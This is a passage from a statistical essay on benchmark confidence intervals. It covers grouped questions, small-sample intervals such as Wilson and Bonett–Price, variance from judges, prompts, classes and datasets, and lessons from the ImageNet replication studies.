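| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 | 2,900 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a less precise score. The same formula applies to the differences between two models' scores, and the correction may be smaller if both models tend to score low on the same passages.

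A bootstrap that redraws whole groups estimates the same standard error, and Chandrahas includes one in the *evalci* software. Miller's threefold ratio comes from questions about the same passage, though the paper accompanying the software attributes it to repeated answers to the same question. Repeated answers could produce a ratio of 3 only with at least nine runs per question.

### Why redrawing questions is enough

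When a model answers every question several times, it may seem that a bootstrap should redraw both the questions and the runs within each question. Redrawing the questions is enough, because the variance of their average scores, $b + w/R$, already includes the luck of the runs. (Here $b$ is again the variance between questions and $w$ the average run variance.)

Redrawing the runs as well adds another $\frac{R-1}{R} \cdot \frac{w}{R}$ and so counts part of the run variance twice. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this about the two-level bootstrap they used for their programming benchmark. In their simulations, the double counting widened the intervals by only 0.3% to 4.8%, because $w/R$ was small compared with $b$, and raised coverage slightly, to between 94.9% and 95.6%. They kept the two-level version because a bootstrap on 99 problems tends to give slightly too narrow an interval, and the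 extra width roughly offsets this.

The two errors may not cancel in other settings. Run variance makes up a larger share of the total variance in a paired comparison. In the earlier example of two models that agree on 95% of questions, a two-level bootstrap with five runs would make the interval 19% too wide.

### Intervals for small benchmarks

Using the correct unit doesn't guarantee correct coverage when there are few units. The usual formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions for models whose true accuracy was drawn uniformly from 0% to 100%. With 100 independent questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Coverage was worse with fewer questions, and the bootstrap also did poorly.

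For one model's score on independent questions, they recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. With $\hat{p}$ for the observed accuracy and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The Wilson score interval contains every possible true accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that true accuracy rather than from the observed score. For 29 correct answers out of 30, the interval runs from 83.3% to 99.4%, whereas the usual formula gives an upper limit above 100%. For 30 out of 30, it runs from 88.6% to 100%.

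The Bayesian interval starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. After $k$ correct answers out of $n$, the probabilities of those accuracies follow a Beta distribution with parameters $1+k$ and $1+n-k$, and the interval covers its middle 95%. For 30 correct answers out of 30, the interval is 88.8% to 99.9%.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested many more methods on 15 to 100 items, using simulated scores with a wide range of distributions and small samples of real benchmark results. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for simulated right-or-wrong scores.

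| Questions | Usual formula | Bootstrap | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | 69% | 96% |
| 30 | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| 50 | 88% | 88% | 95% |
| 100 | 91% | 91% | 95% |

The usual formula and the bootstrap do so badly in the simulations partly because these include accuracies as extreme as 2% and 98%. A model with 2% accuracy gets all 15 questions wrong 74% of the time, and both intervals then have zero width. On the samples from real benchmarks, both methods had about 85% coverage with 15 questions and 95% with 100. The Wilson interval had about 96% coverage throughout, so there is no drawback to preferring it.

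For continuous scores from 0 to 1, Arawjo recommends computing a t-interval on the log-odds scale and converting it back, which keeps the interval within that range.

The two papers disagree about paired comparisons of right-or-wrong scores. Bowyer and colleagues favour a Bayesian model that estimates both accuracies and the correlation between them. Arawjo prefers the Bonett–Price interval. If only model A is right on $n_A$ questions and only model B on $n_B$, this interval sets $p_A = (n_A+1)/(n+2)$ and $p_B = (n_B+1)/(n+2)$ and reports

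$$p_A - p_B \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_A + p_B - (p_A - p_B)^2}{n+2}}$$

Suppose that on 50 questions, model A alone is right on four and model B alone on none. The usual paired formula gives A an advantage of 0.5 to 15.5 points, which looks significant. The Bonett–Price interval runs from −1.3 to 16.7 points, which includes zero. The Bonett–Price interval is more sensible, because if the models were equally good, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all four disagreements favoured the same model.

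Arawjo's evidence makes Bonett–Price the safer default. Its lowest coverage in any simulated setting was 91.7%, compared with 89.0% for the Bayesian method, and it needs only a line of arithmetic. Bowyer and colleagues also tested other accuracy distributions, but they generated most of their data from the same kind of model that their Bayesian analysis assumes, which favours that analysis. Arawjo also found that Bowyer and colleagues' paired method deteriorates beyond about 125 questions, probably because it draws random parameter values without using the data, and few of those values remain plausible when there is a lot of data.

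The Bayesian approach has a clearer advantage when a small benchmark has grouped questions. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, even the clustered standard error gave intervals that were too narrow when there were few questions. Only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each group had the right coverage at every benchmark size. Here too, the simulated data matched the model's assumptions.

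### From target to formula

An evaluator can choose an interval in four steps.

1. State the target by listing what would be new if someone repeated the evaluation.
2. Find the largest unit that would be replaced as a whole. If new questions would arrive with new passages, the unit is the passage.
3. Combine the scores within each unit before calculating any spread. For a comparison, use the differences between the two models' scores.
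4. Choose the formula according to the unit and how many of them there are.

| The conclusion is about | Unit to redraw | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot tasks from exactly this dataset | Task | $\bar{A} \pm 1.96\,s/\sqrt{T}$ |
| New images of the same classes | Image, or group of related images | Disjoint tasks with a suitable number of queries, or overlapping tasks with a standard error that includes $d$ |
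| The model's expected score on exactly these questions | Run | $\bar{s} \pm 1.96\sqrt{w/(NR)}$ |
| New independent questions, one run each | Question | Wilson for one model and Bonett–Price for a pair; with several hundred questions or more, the usual formula |
| New independent questions, several runs each | Question | The usual formula applied to each question's average |
| New questions in related groups | Group | Clustered standard error, or a Bayesian model with group effects if there are few groups |

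With very few units, no formula is dependable. Arawjo's software, *evalstats*, reports no interval at all for fewer than 15 items.

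## What if the conclusion is about new classes, datasets, prompts or judges?

The intervals described so far account for the variation from new tasks, images, questions or runs and keep everything else the same, but conclusions often go further. Someone who calls a model good at recognising textures usually means more than the seven kinds in a test set, and someone who calls a chatbot safe doesn't just mean that one grader rated it safe.

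### A factor observed at one level

A factor is anything that could differ between evaluations, such as the judge that grades the answers, and its possible values are called levels. A judge is fixed or random depending on the conclusion. It is fixed if a contract names one grading program, but random if the evaluator picked one language model when a dozen others would have done as well, because that model stands for them all.

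Suppose a judge marks each of $N$ answers right or wrong. Let $J$ be the amount by which this judge's leniency raises the average score, compared with the average over all suitable judges. The score on item $i$ is then

$$s_i = \mu + J + e_i$$

where $\mu$ is the expected score over all judges and $e_i$ is the variation from item to item. With a single judge, every score contains the same $J$. The data would look identical if $\mu$ were 0.72 and $J$ zero, or if $\mu$ were 0.69 and $J$ were 0.03, so no formula can separate the two. The variance of $J$ is just as inaccessible, because a single value has no spread.

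If the item scores have a variance of 0.2, as they do when a model scores about 72%, and $J$ has a standard deviation of 0.03 across judges, then the variance of the average score around $\mu$ is $0.2/N + 0.03^2$. The usual formula includes only the first term.

| Items | 95% margin over items alone, in points | Actual standard error, in points | Coverage of the expected score over all judges |
|---|---|---|---|
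| 100 | ± 8.8 | 5.4 | 90% |
| 1,000 | ± 2.8 | 3.3 | 60% |
| 10,000 | ± 0.9 | 3.0 | 23% |

Leaving out the variance between judges makes little difference at 100 items, but at 10,000 items the interval mostly describes the result under one judge. Having three judges grade the same 1,000 items would give a standard error of 2.2 points, which is smaller than one judge would give on 10,000 items, and would take 3,000 grades instead of 10,000.

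With two or three levels, an evaluator can estimate the variance, but only very roughly. The next table is for an evaluator who measures each level's average precisely and finds that the averages have a standard deviation of 3 points. The multiplier comes from the t-distribution.

| Levels sampled | Multiplier | 95% margin for new levels, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | ± 27 |
| 3 | 4.30 | ± 7.5 |
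| 5 | 2.78 | ± 3.7 |
| 10 | 2.26 | ± 2.1 |
| 20 | 2.09 | ± 1.4 |

The same arithmetic applies to judges, prompts, classes and datasets.

### Seven kinds of texture

Few-shot benchmarks test on several classes, but the confidence interval doesn't account for the variation between them. The test portion of DTD, for example, has only seven of the dataset's 47 texture classes. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) explains that the dataset's makers took the classes from a psychological study of the words people use for textures.

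Lafargue and colleagues drew seven disjoint 5-way tasks from seven classes. The tasks share no images, but any two share at least three classes, and each class appears in five of the seven tasks on average. Lafargue and colleagues reason that, because no image is repeated, both the classes and the images can count as independent draws from an underlying distribution. That is reasonable for the images but not for the classes.

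The spread between task scores reveals very little about how much the classes matter. Suppose a model's accuracy varies between texture classes with a standard deviation of $\kappa$, whatever the other classes in the task. A new set of seven classes would shift the overall average with variance $\kappa^2/7$. But two tasks that each use five of the same seven classes have similar mixtures, so the variance that the classes add to a task score is only

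$$\frac{\kappa^2}{5}\left(1 - \frac{5}{7}\right) = \frac{2\kappa^2}{35}$$

The formula for the open interval divides this by the number of tasks, which is also seven, so it includes about 6% of the variance that new classes would cause.

If $\kappa$ is 10 points, the choice of classes contributes a standard error of 3.8 points. For logistic regression on CLIP features, the published open interval of ±4.5 points implies a standard error of 1.8 points. Combining the two standard errors and keeping the multiplier for seven units gives an interval of roughly ±10 points for new textures.

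Large datasets have the same problem. The test portion of Quickdraw has 7.7 million drawings but only about 50 classes. With the same $\kappa$, the choice of classes alone would give a margin of 2.8 points, compared with the published ±0.36. Triantafillou and colleagues split Omniglot by alphabet, and its 659 test characters come from 20 alphabets, so the sample size for a conclusion about unfamiliar writing systems is 20.

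An evaluator who wants an interval for new classes can average each class's accuracy over many tasks and compute the standard error from those averages. This is approximate, because a class is harder to identify when similar classes appear in the same task. Testing on more classes would help more than any formula. A feature network that never trained on DTD could be tested on all 47 DTD classes. The standard error due to the choice of classes would then fall to about 1.5 points, provided nobody had used the other 40 classes to tune the method.

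### Averages over a suite of datasets

Developers often test a model on several datasets and report the average. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) computes intervals for such averages on the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB). VTAB's 19 datasets cover varied tasks, including recognising animals, detecting cancerous tissue and judging an object's orientation. Each has between 711 and 73,728 test items.

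The bootstrap procedure resamples the test items within each dataset, recomputes the 19 accuracies and averages them. The leading model scored 68.0%, with an 83.4% interval from 67.8% to 68.1%. That level is suited to checking whether two models' intervals overlap. The runner-up scored 67.6%, and the interval for the difference between the two models included zero. Longjohn and her co-authors did not have the results for individual items, so they simulated them from the leaderboard accuracies. The simulation leaves out any tendency of two models to fail on the same images.

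Every round of this bootstrap uses the same 19 datasets, so the interval describes the average over those 19. An interval for datasets of the same kind must reflect how much accuracy differs between datasets. If a model's accuracies had a standard deviation of 20 points across the 19, which is plausible for such a mixed collection, the margin would be 9.6 points instead of a fraction of a point.

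For a comparison between two models, the relevant spread is that of the differences between their scores, which is usually much smaller than the spread of either model's scores. If one model's lead over another varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 3 points, the margin of error is about 1.4 points with 19 datasets and 3.7 with five. Counting wins doesn't make up for having few datasets. If two methods were equally good, the chance that one of them would win on all five datasets is 1 in 16, so five wins out of five would not be significant at the 5% level, though six out of six would be.

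Longjohn and colleagues also fit a Bayesian hierarchical model, in which each evaluated model's accuracies on the 19 datasets come from its own Beta distribution. This treats the datasets as a sample from a wider population, so an analyst could use it to predict accuracy on a twentieth. But the intervals they publish are again for the average over the 19.

With few datasets, much of such a model's precision can come from its assumptions. Longjohn and colleagues illustrate the benefits with two simulated models, A and B, on three datasets. The two score identically on the large datasets, but on the small one B gets 115 of 200 questions right and A gets 100. The bootstrap interval for the difference includes zero, while the Bayesian interval correctly favours B. But the prior distributions were centred on 50% accuracy for A and 52.5% for B, so they favoured B before any answers were included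 in the analysis.

Whether VTAB's 19 datasets can represent others also depends on what kinds of datasets they are. A model called Rotation came sixth on the plain average, at 60.4%, but first when most of the weight went to datasets about the structure of a scene, such as an object's position or depth. "New datasets of the same kind" could therefore mean different mixtures of datasets, and an evaluator who wants to generalise has to say which mixture the conclusion is about.

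### Prompts and judges

Evaluators can add prompts and judges cheaply, so there is less excuse for having only one. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much they contribute to the variance of a score. The design is crossed, meaning that every judge grades every item under every prompt, and several times over. A mixed model then estimates a variance for each factor and for each pair of factors. With $N$ items, $V$ prompts, $M$ judges and $R$ repetitions, and leaving out the terms for temperature, the variance of the average score is

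$$\frac{\sigma_I^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_J^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{IP}^2}{NV} + \frac{\sigma_{IJ}^2}{NM} + \frac{\sigma_{PJ}^2}{VM} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{NVM} + \frac{\sigma_\rho^2}{NVMR}$$

The first three terms are for items, prompts and judges, and the next three are for their interactions. For example, $\sigma_{IJ}^2$ is large if a judge who is lenient overall is harsh on particular items. The last two are for leftover variation and for differences between repetitions. Adding items shrinks only the terms with $N$ in the denominator, so the total cannot fall below the sum of the second, third and sixth terms.

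The first application uses AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots give unsafe answers. Messing collected four language models' responses to 36 prompts and, after excluding three refusals to answer, had three judge models grade the remaining 141. The judges rated 94% of the responses safe and disagreed mainly about the rest.

| Source of variance in the average safety score | Share |
|---|---|
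| Judges | 43.8% |
| Items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item–judge interaction | 16.7% |
| Prompt–judge interaction | 12.4% |
| Everything else, including prompts on their own | 6.3% |

The three terms that involve judges add up to 73%. With any one judge left out, the sum stays between 68% and 83%, so no single judge explains the result.

Messing used these components to predict the standard error of other designs. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would reduce it by 49% at nine times the cost. Using all five prompts with eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as the one-judge, one-prompt design and reduce the standard error only about 5% further. The published shares imply that spending the ninefold budget on new items alone would reduce the standard error by only about a tenth, because one judge's leniency would still affect every grade.

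In the safety application and another that rated political leanings, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. If the corrected ones are right, nominal 95% intervals would have 44% to 64% coverage for new prompts and judges.

Messing treats judges inconsistently. The model labels them as fixed, because evaluators choose judges deliberately and seldom want to generalise to a population of them, but the formula includes $\sigma_J^2/M$, which belongs there only if other judges could have taken their place. For a fixed panel the interval is therefore too wide, and in Messing's simulations its coverage was 99% to 100%. For new judges it is too narrow, because a multiplier of 1.96 does not account for the uncertainty in a variance estimated from only three judges. If judge effects are normally distributed, a 95% interval for their true standard deviation runs from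 about half the estimate to more than six times it.

The variance shares also differ greatly between benchmarks. On MMLU, where an answer key replaces the judge, items accounted for 80% of the variance and all the terms involving prompts for only 2.7%. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. A fifth wording did not tell the models to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded it, arguing that prompt variants must ask for the same thing in the same format. Including it and counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share from 2.7% to 70%. Prompt variance depends on which prompts count as acceptable, so the evaluator has to decide that before estimating it.

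Messing checked coverage directly on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Three judges each graded 4,676 of these contests with five prompts, and the target was the average over all 15 judge-prompt combinations. Intervals based on one judge and one prompt had roughly the right coverage with 100 contests, but coverage fell to 78% with 2,000, the same pattern as in the worked example.

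Comparing two models with the same judge and prompt cancels part of this variance, because a judge who is lenient to everyone raises both scores equally. A judge's preference for one model's style does not cancel, and Messing's decomposition has no term for it. The paper does estimate a similar interaction on Terminal-Bench 2.0, between models and harnesses, the software that supplies an agent's instructions and tools. Some models work better with some harnesses than with others, and Messing estimated the standard deviation of this effect at 3.5 points. With a single harness, it gives the gap between two models a standard error of $3.5\sqrt{2}$, or 4.9 points, however many tasks they attempt. The leaderboard's own intervals, based on reruns of the same 89 tasks, separate four of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models, while intervals that allow for other harnesses separate none.

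### One score with four intervals

*Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) shows how the interval changes with which factor is resampled. In its benchmark, adapted from a detective board game, a player reads a mystery piece by piece and answers questions after each piece. Five students and a range of language models from 2024 and 2025 worked through 11 cases with 37 questions in total. Leelawat and Griffin fitted a normal curve to the students' scores and expressed each model's score as a percentile of human performance. They then bootstrapped the students, the questions and five repeated runs, first separately and then together.

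| What the bootstrap redraws | GPT-5, at the 98th percentile | GPT-4.1, at the 53rd percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 96–98 | 45–61 |
| Questions | 90–100 | 34–71 |
| Human players | 93–100 | 1–82 |
| All three | 86–100 | 0–91 |

An evaluator who redrew only the runs would conclude that GPT-4.1 performs like an average person. If the evaluator redrew all three factors, the data would barely constrain GPT-4.1's percentile, but they would still support the claim that GPT-5 is well above average.

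Leelawat and Griffin describe the uncertainty from questions and from humans as roughly equal. That fits GPT-5, but for GPT-4.1 the interval over humans is more than twice as wide as the interval over questions. The difference comes from the percentile scale. The mean score of five students has a standard error of about 0.16 on the benchmark's scale of 0 to 3, and a shift of that size moves a model in the middle of the human range by about 17 percentile points but one near the top by 4 or less.

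Even the widest intervals keep some factors fixed, including the judge. GPT-4.1 graded every answer, including its own. It agreed exactly with human markers on 87.4% of trial answers, about as often as the markers agreed with one another (88.6%), but this does not rule out a small bias towards certain models. The bootstrap also resamples questions individually, although each case has two to five. If a model that misreads a case tends to miss several of its questions, the 11 cases are the independent units and the intervals should be even wider.

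### Is a benchmark a random sample of anything?

An interval for new items assumes that the benchmark's items are a random sample from some population. The most direct test of this assumption is to build the benchmark again. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for the image benchmark ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected new photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period, and paid online annotators to check them using nearly the same instructions. The new test set had 10,000 images, enough for a margin of error of at most one percentage point.

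Every model did worse, typically by 11 to 14 points. The most accurate one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Sampling error in the two test sets gives that difference a 95% margin of about one point, so the drop was 11 times the margin.

Recht and colleagues mainly suspected the way they had selected the images. An image's selection frequency is the share of annotators who say it shows the object in question. The researchers built three test sets from the same pool of photographs, using a different selection rule for each, and removed wrongly labelled images by hand.

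| How they chose images for each class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| To match the frequencies of the original images | 73% | −11.8 |
| At random from those with a frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 |
| The ten with the highest frequency | 93% | +2.1 |

The original images had an average frequency of 71% in the same experiment. All three rules are defensible, yet accuracy differs by 14 points between them. A confidence interval computed from any one of these test sets would not reflect this difference.

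The first rule should have reproduced the original difficulty but did not. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces the failure to noise in the measured selection frequencies, since only about ten annotators saw each image. Suppose eight out of ten annotators select a photograph. If it comes from the raw Flickr pool, where many pictures show the object poorly, its true selection frequency is probably below 80%. An ImageNet photograph with the same measured frequency is more likely to have a true frequency above 80%, because ImageNet's makers had already removed such pictures. Matching the two on measured frequency therefore pairs clear originals with less clear replacements.

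In a simple version of their model, when images are matched using $n$ annotators, a share $n/(n+\alpha+\beta)$ of them has the frequencies of the original dataset and the rest has those of the unfiltered pool. The parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the spread of frequencies in that pool. With ten annotators and both parameters equal to 2, 29% of the new test set would be no better than unfiltered candidates. Using more annotators per photograph would reduce this percentage, however many photographs were collected. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five annotators instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

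They then had 40 annotators look at each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured a slightly higher frequency for the new images. Reweighting the new images to match the newly measured frequencies cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Frequencies measured with 40 annotators still contain some noise, and a statistical model that allows for it reduced the drop to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. On this estimate, about 8.1 of the 11.7 points came from the selection of images. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that differences between individual annotators, which they did not model, may account for some of the remainder. Another possible cause is that the original images were checked twice, years apart, and the new ones only once.

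The finding explains much of the discrepancy, but the original intervals still failed to account for it. A careful team with full documentation tried to draw a second sample from the same population and missed by far more than sampling error because of a detail nobody had noticed.

### Why the rankings held up better

The order of the models hardly changed. Of eight ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues list as examples, from first to last place among more than 60, none moved by more than three places. The new accuracy was close to a linear function of the old one:

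$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2 \text{ points}$$

A 5-point lead on the original images thus became a lead of about 5.5 points on the new ones. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for selection, the relationship was still linear, with a slope of 1.01 ± 0.09.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen, without claiming that it is the true explanation. Each model has a skill $s$, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal curve with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$. The expected accuracy is then

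$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s - m}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + 1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. A harder test set has a larger $m$, which lowers every model's accuracy but cannot change their order. With $\tau$ unchanged, a shift in difficulty that takes one model from 80% to 69% takes another from 75% to 63%. This is the benefit of pairing again, but for a systematic shift instead of a random one.

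The evidence is limited, partly because the accuracies in the list of examples ranged from 35% to 83%, and models that far apart would stay in order under almost any change. Among the top models, whose scores were close, the first dropped to third and the fourth rose to first. All the models were also image classifiers of the same era, developed for the same benchmark, so harder photographs were likely to lower all their scores. A change in format can affect some language models more than others. In a study Messing cites, small changes to the order of the answer choices moved models by up to eight places on an MMLU leaderboard.

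### For and against an imaginary population

People who treat test items as a random sample from a population can accept that nobody drew them at random and still call the assumption a useful idealisation. Without some population, a score can't support conclusions about any image or question outside the test set. With one, the interval shows whether there are enough items to support a conclusion if the selection was perfect. If two models can't be distinguished under that generous assumption, accounting for how the items were actually chosen will rarely make the evidence stronger.

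The objection is that the population is often defined only by the procedure that produced the benchmark, so small changes in the procedure change the population. Recht and colleagues point out that many ImageNet classes have no exact definition, and that annotators' judgements may depend on who they are, how the task is presented and how much it pays. They conclude that it is hard to say what distribution the data come from. A benchmark can also omit part of its subject. Messing's example is a toxicity test without coded hate speech, which can give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

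The objection is strongest against intervals for a single score. The best ImageNet model originally scored 82.9%, plus or minus 0.35 points, but its accuracy on the new images was lower by about 30 times that margin. The interval was therefore a poor guide to accuracy on other photographs of the same objects. The objection is weaker for comparisons because the gaps between models mostly remained, though the replication supports this only for models of a similar kind.

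Benchmark developers can make the random-sample assumption true in one limited sense by collecting twice as many items as they need, dividing them at random, and keeping one half secret for some years. Both halves are then random samples from the same pool, so a drop in score on the secret half beyond sampling error would mean that model developers had tuned their models to the public half. Recht and colleagues knew of no such secret half for ImageNet or CIFAR-10, the two image benchmarks they rebuilt, so they had to imitate the original selection process.
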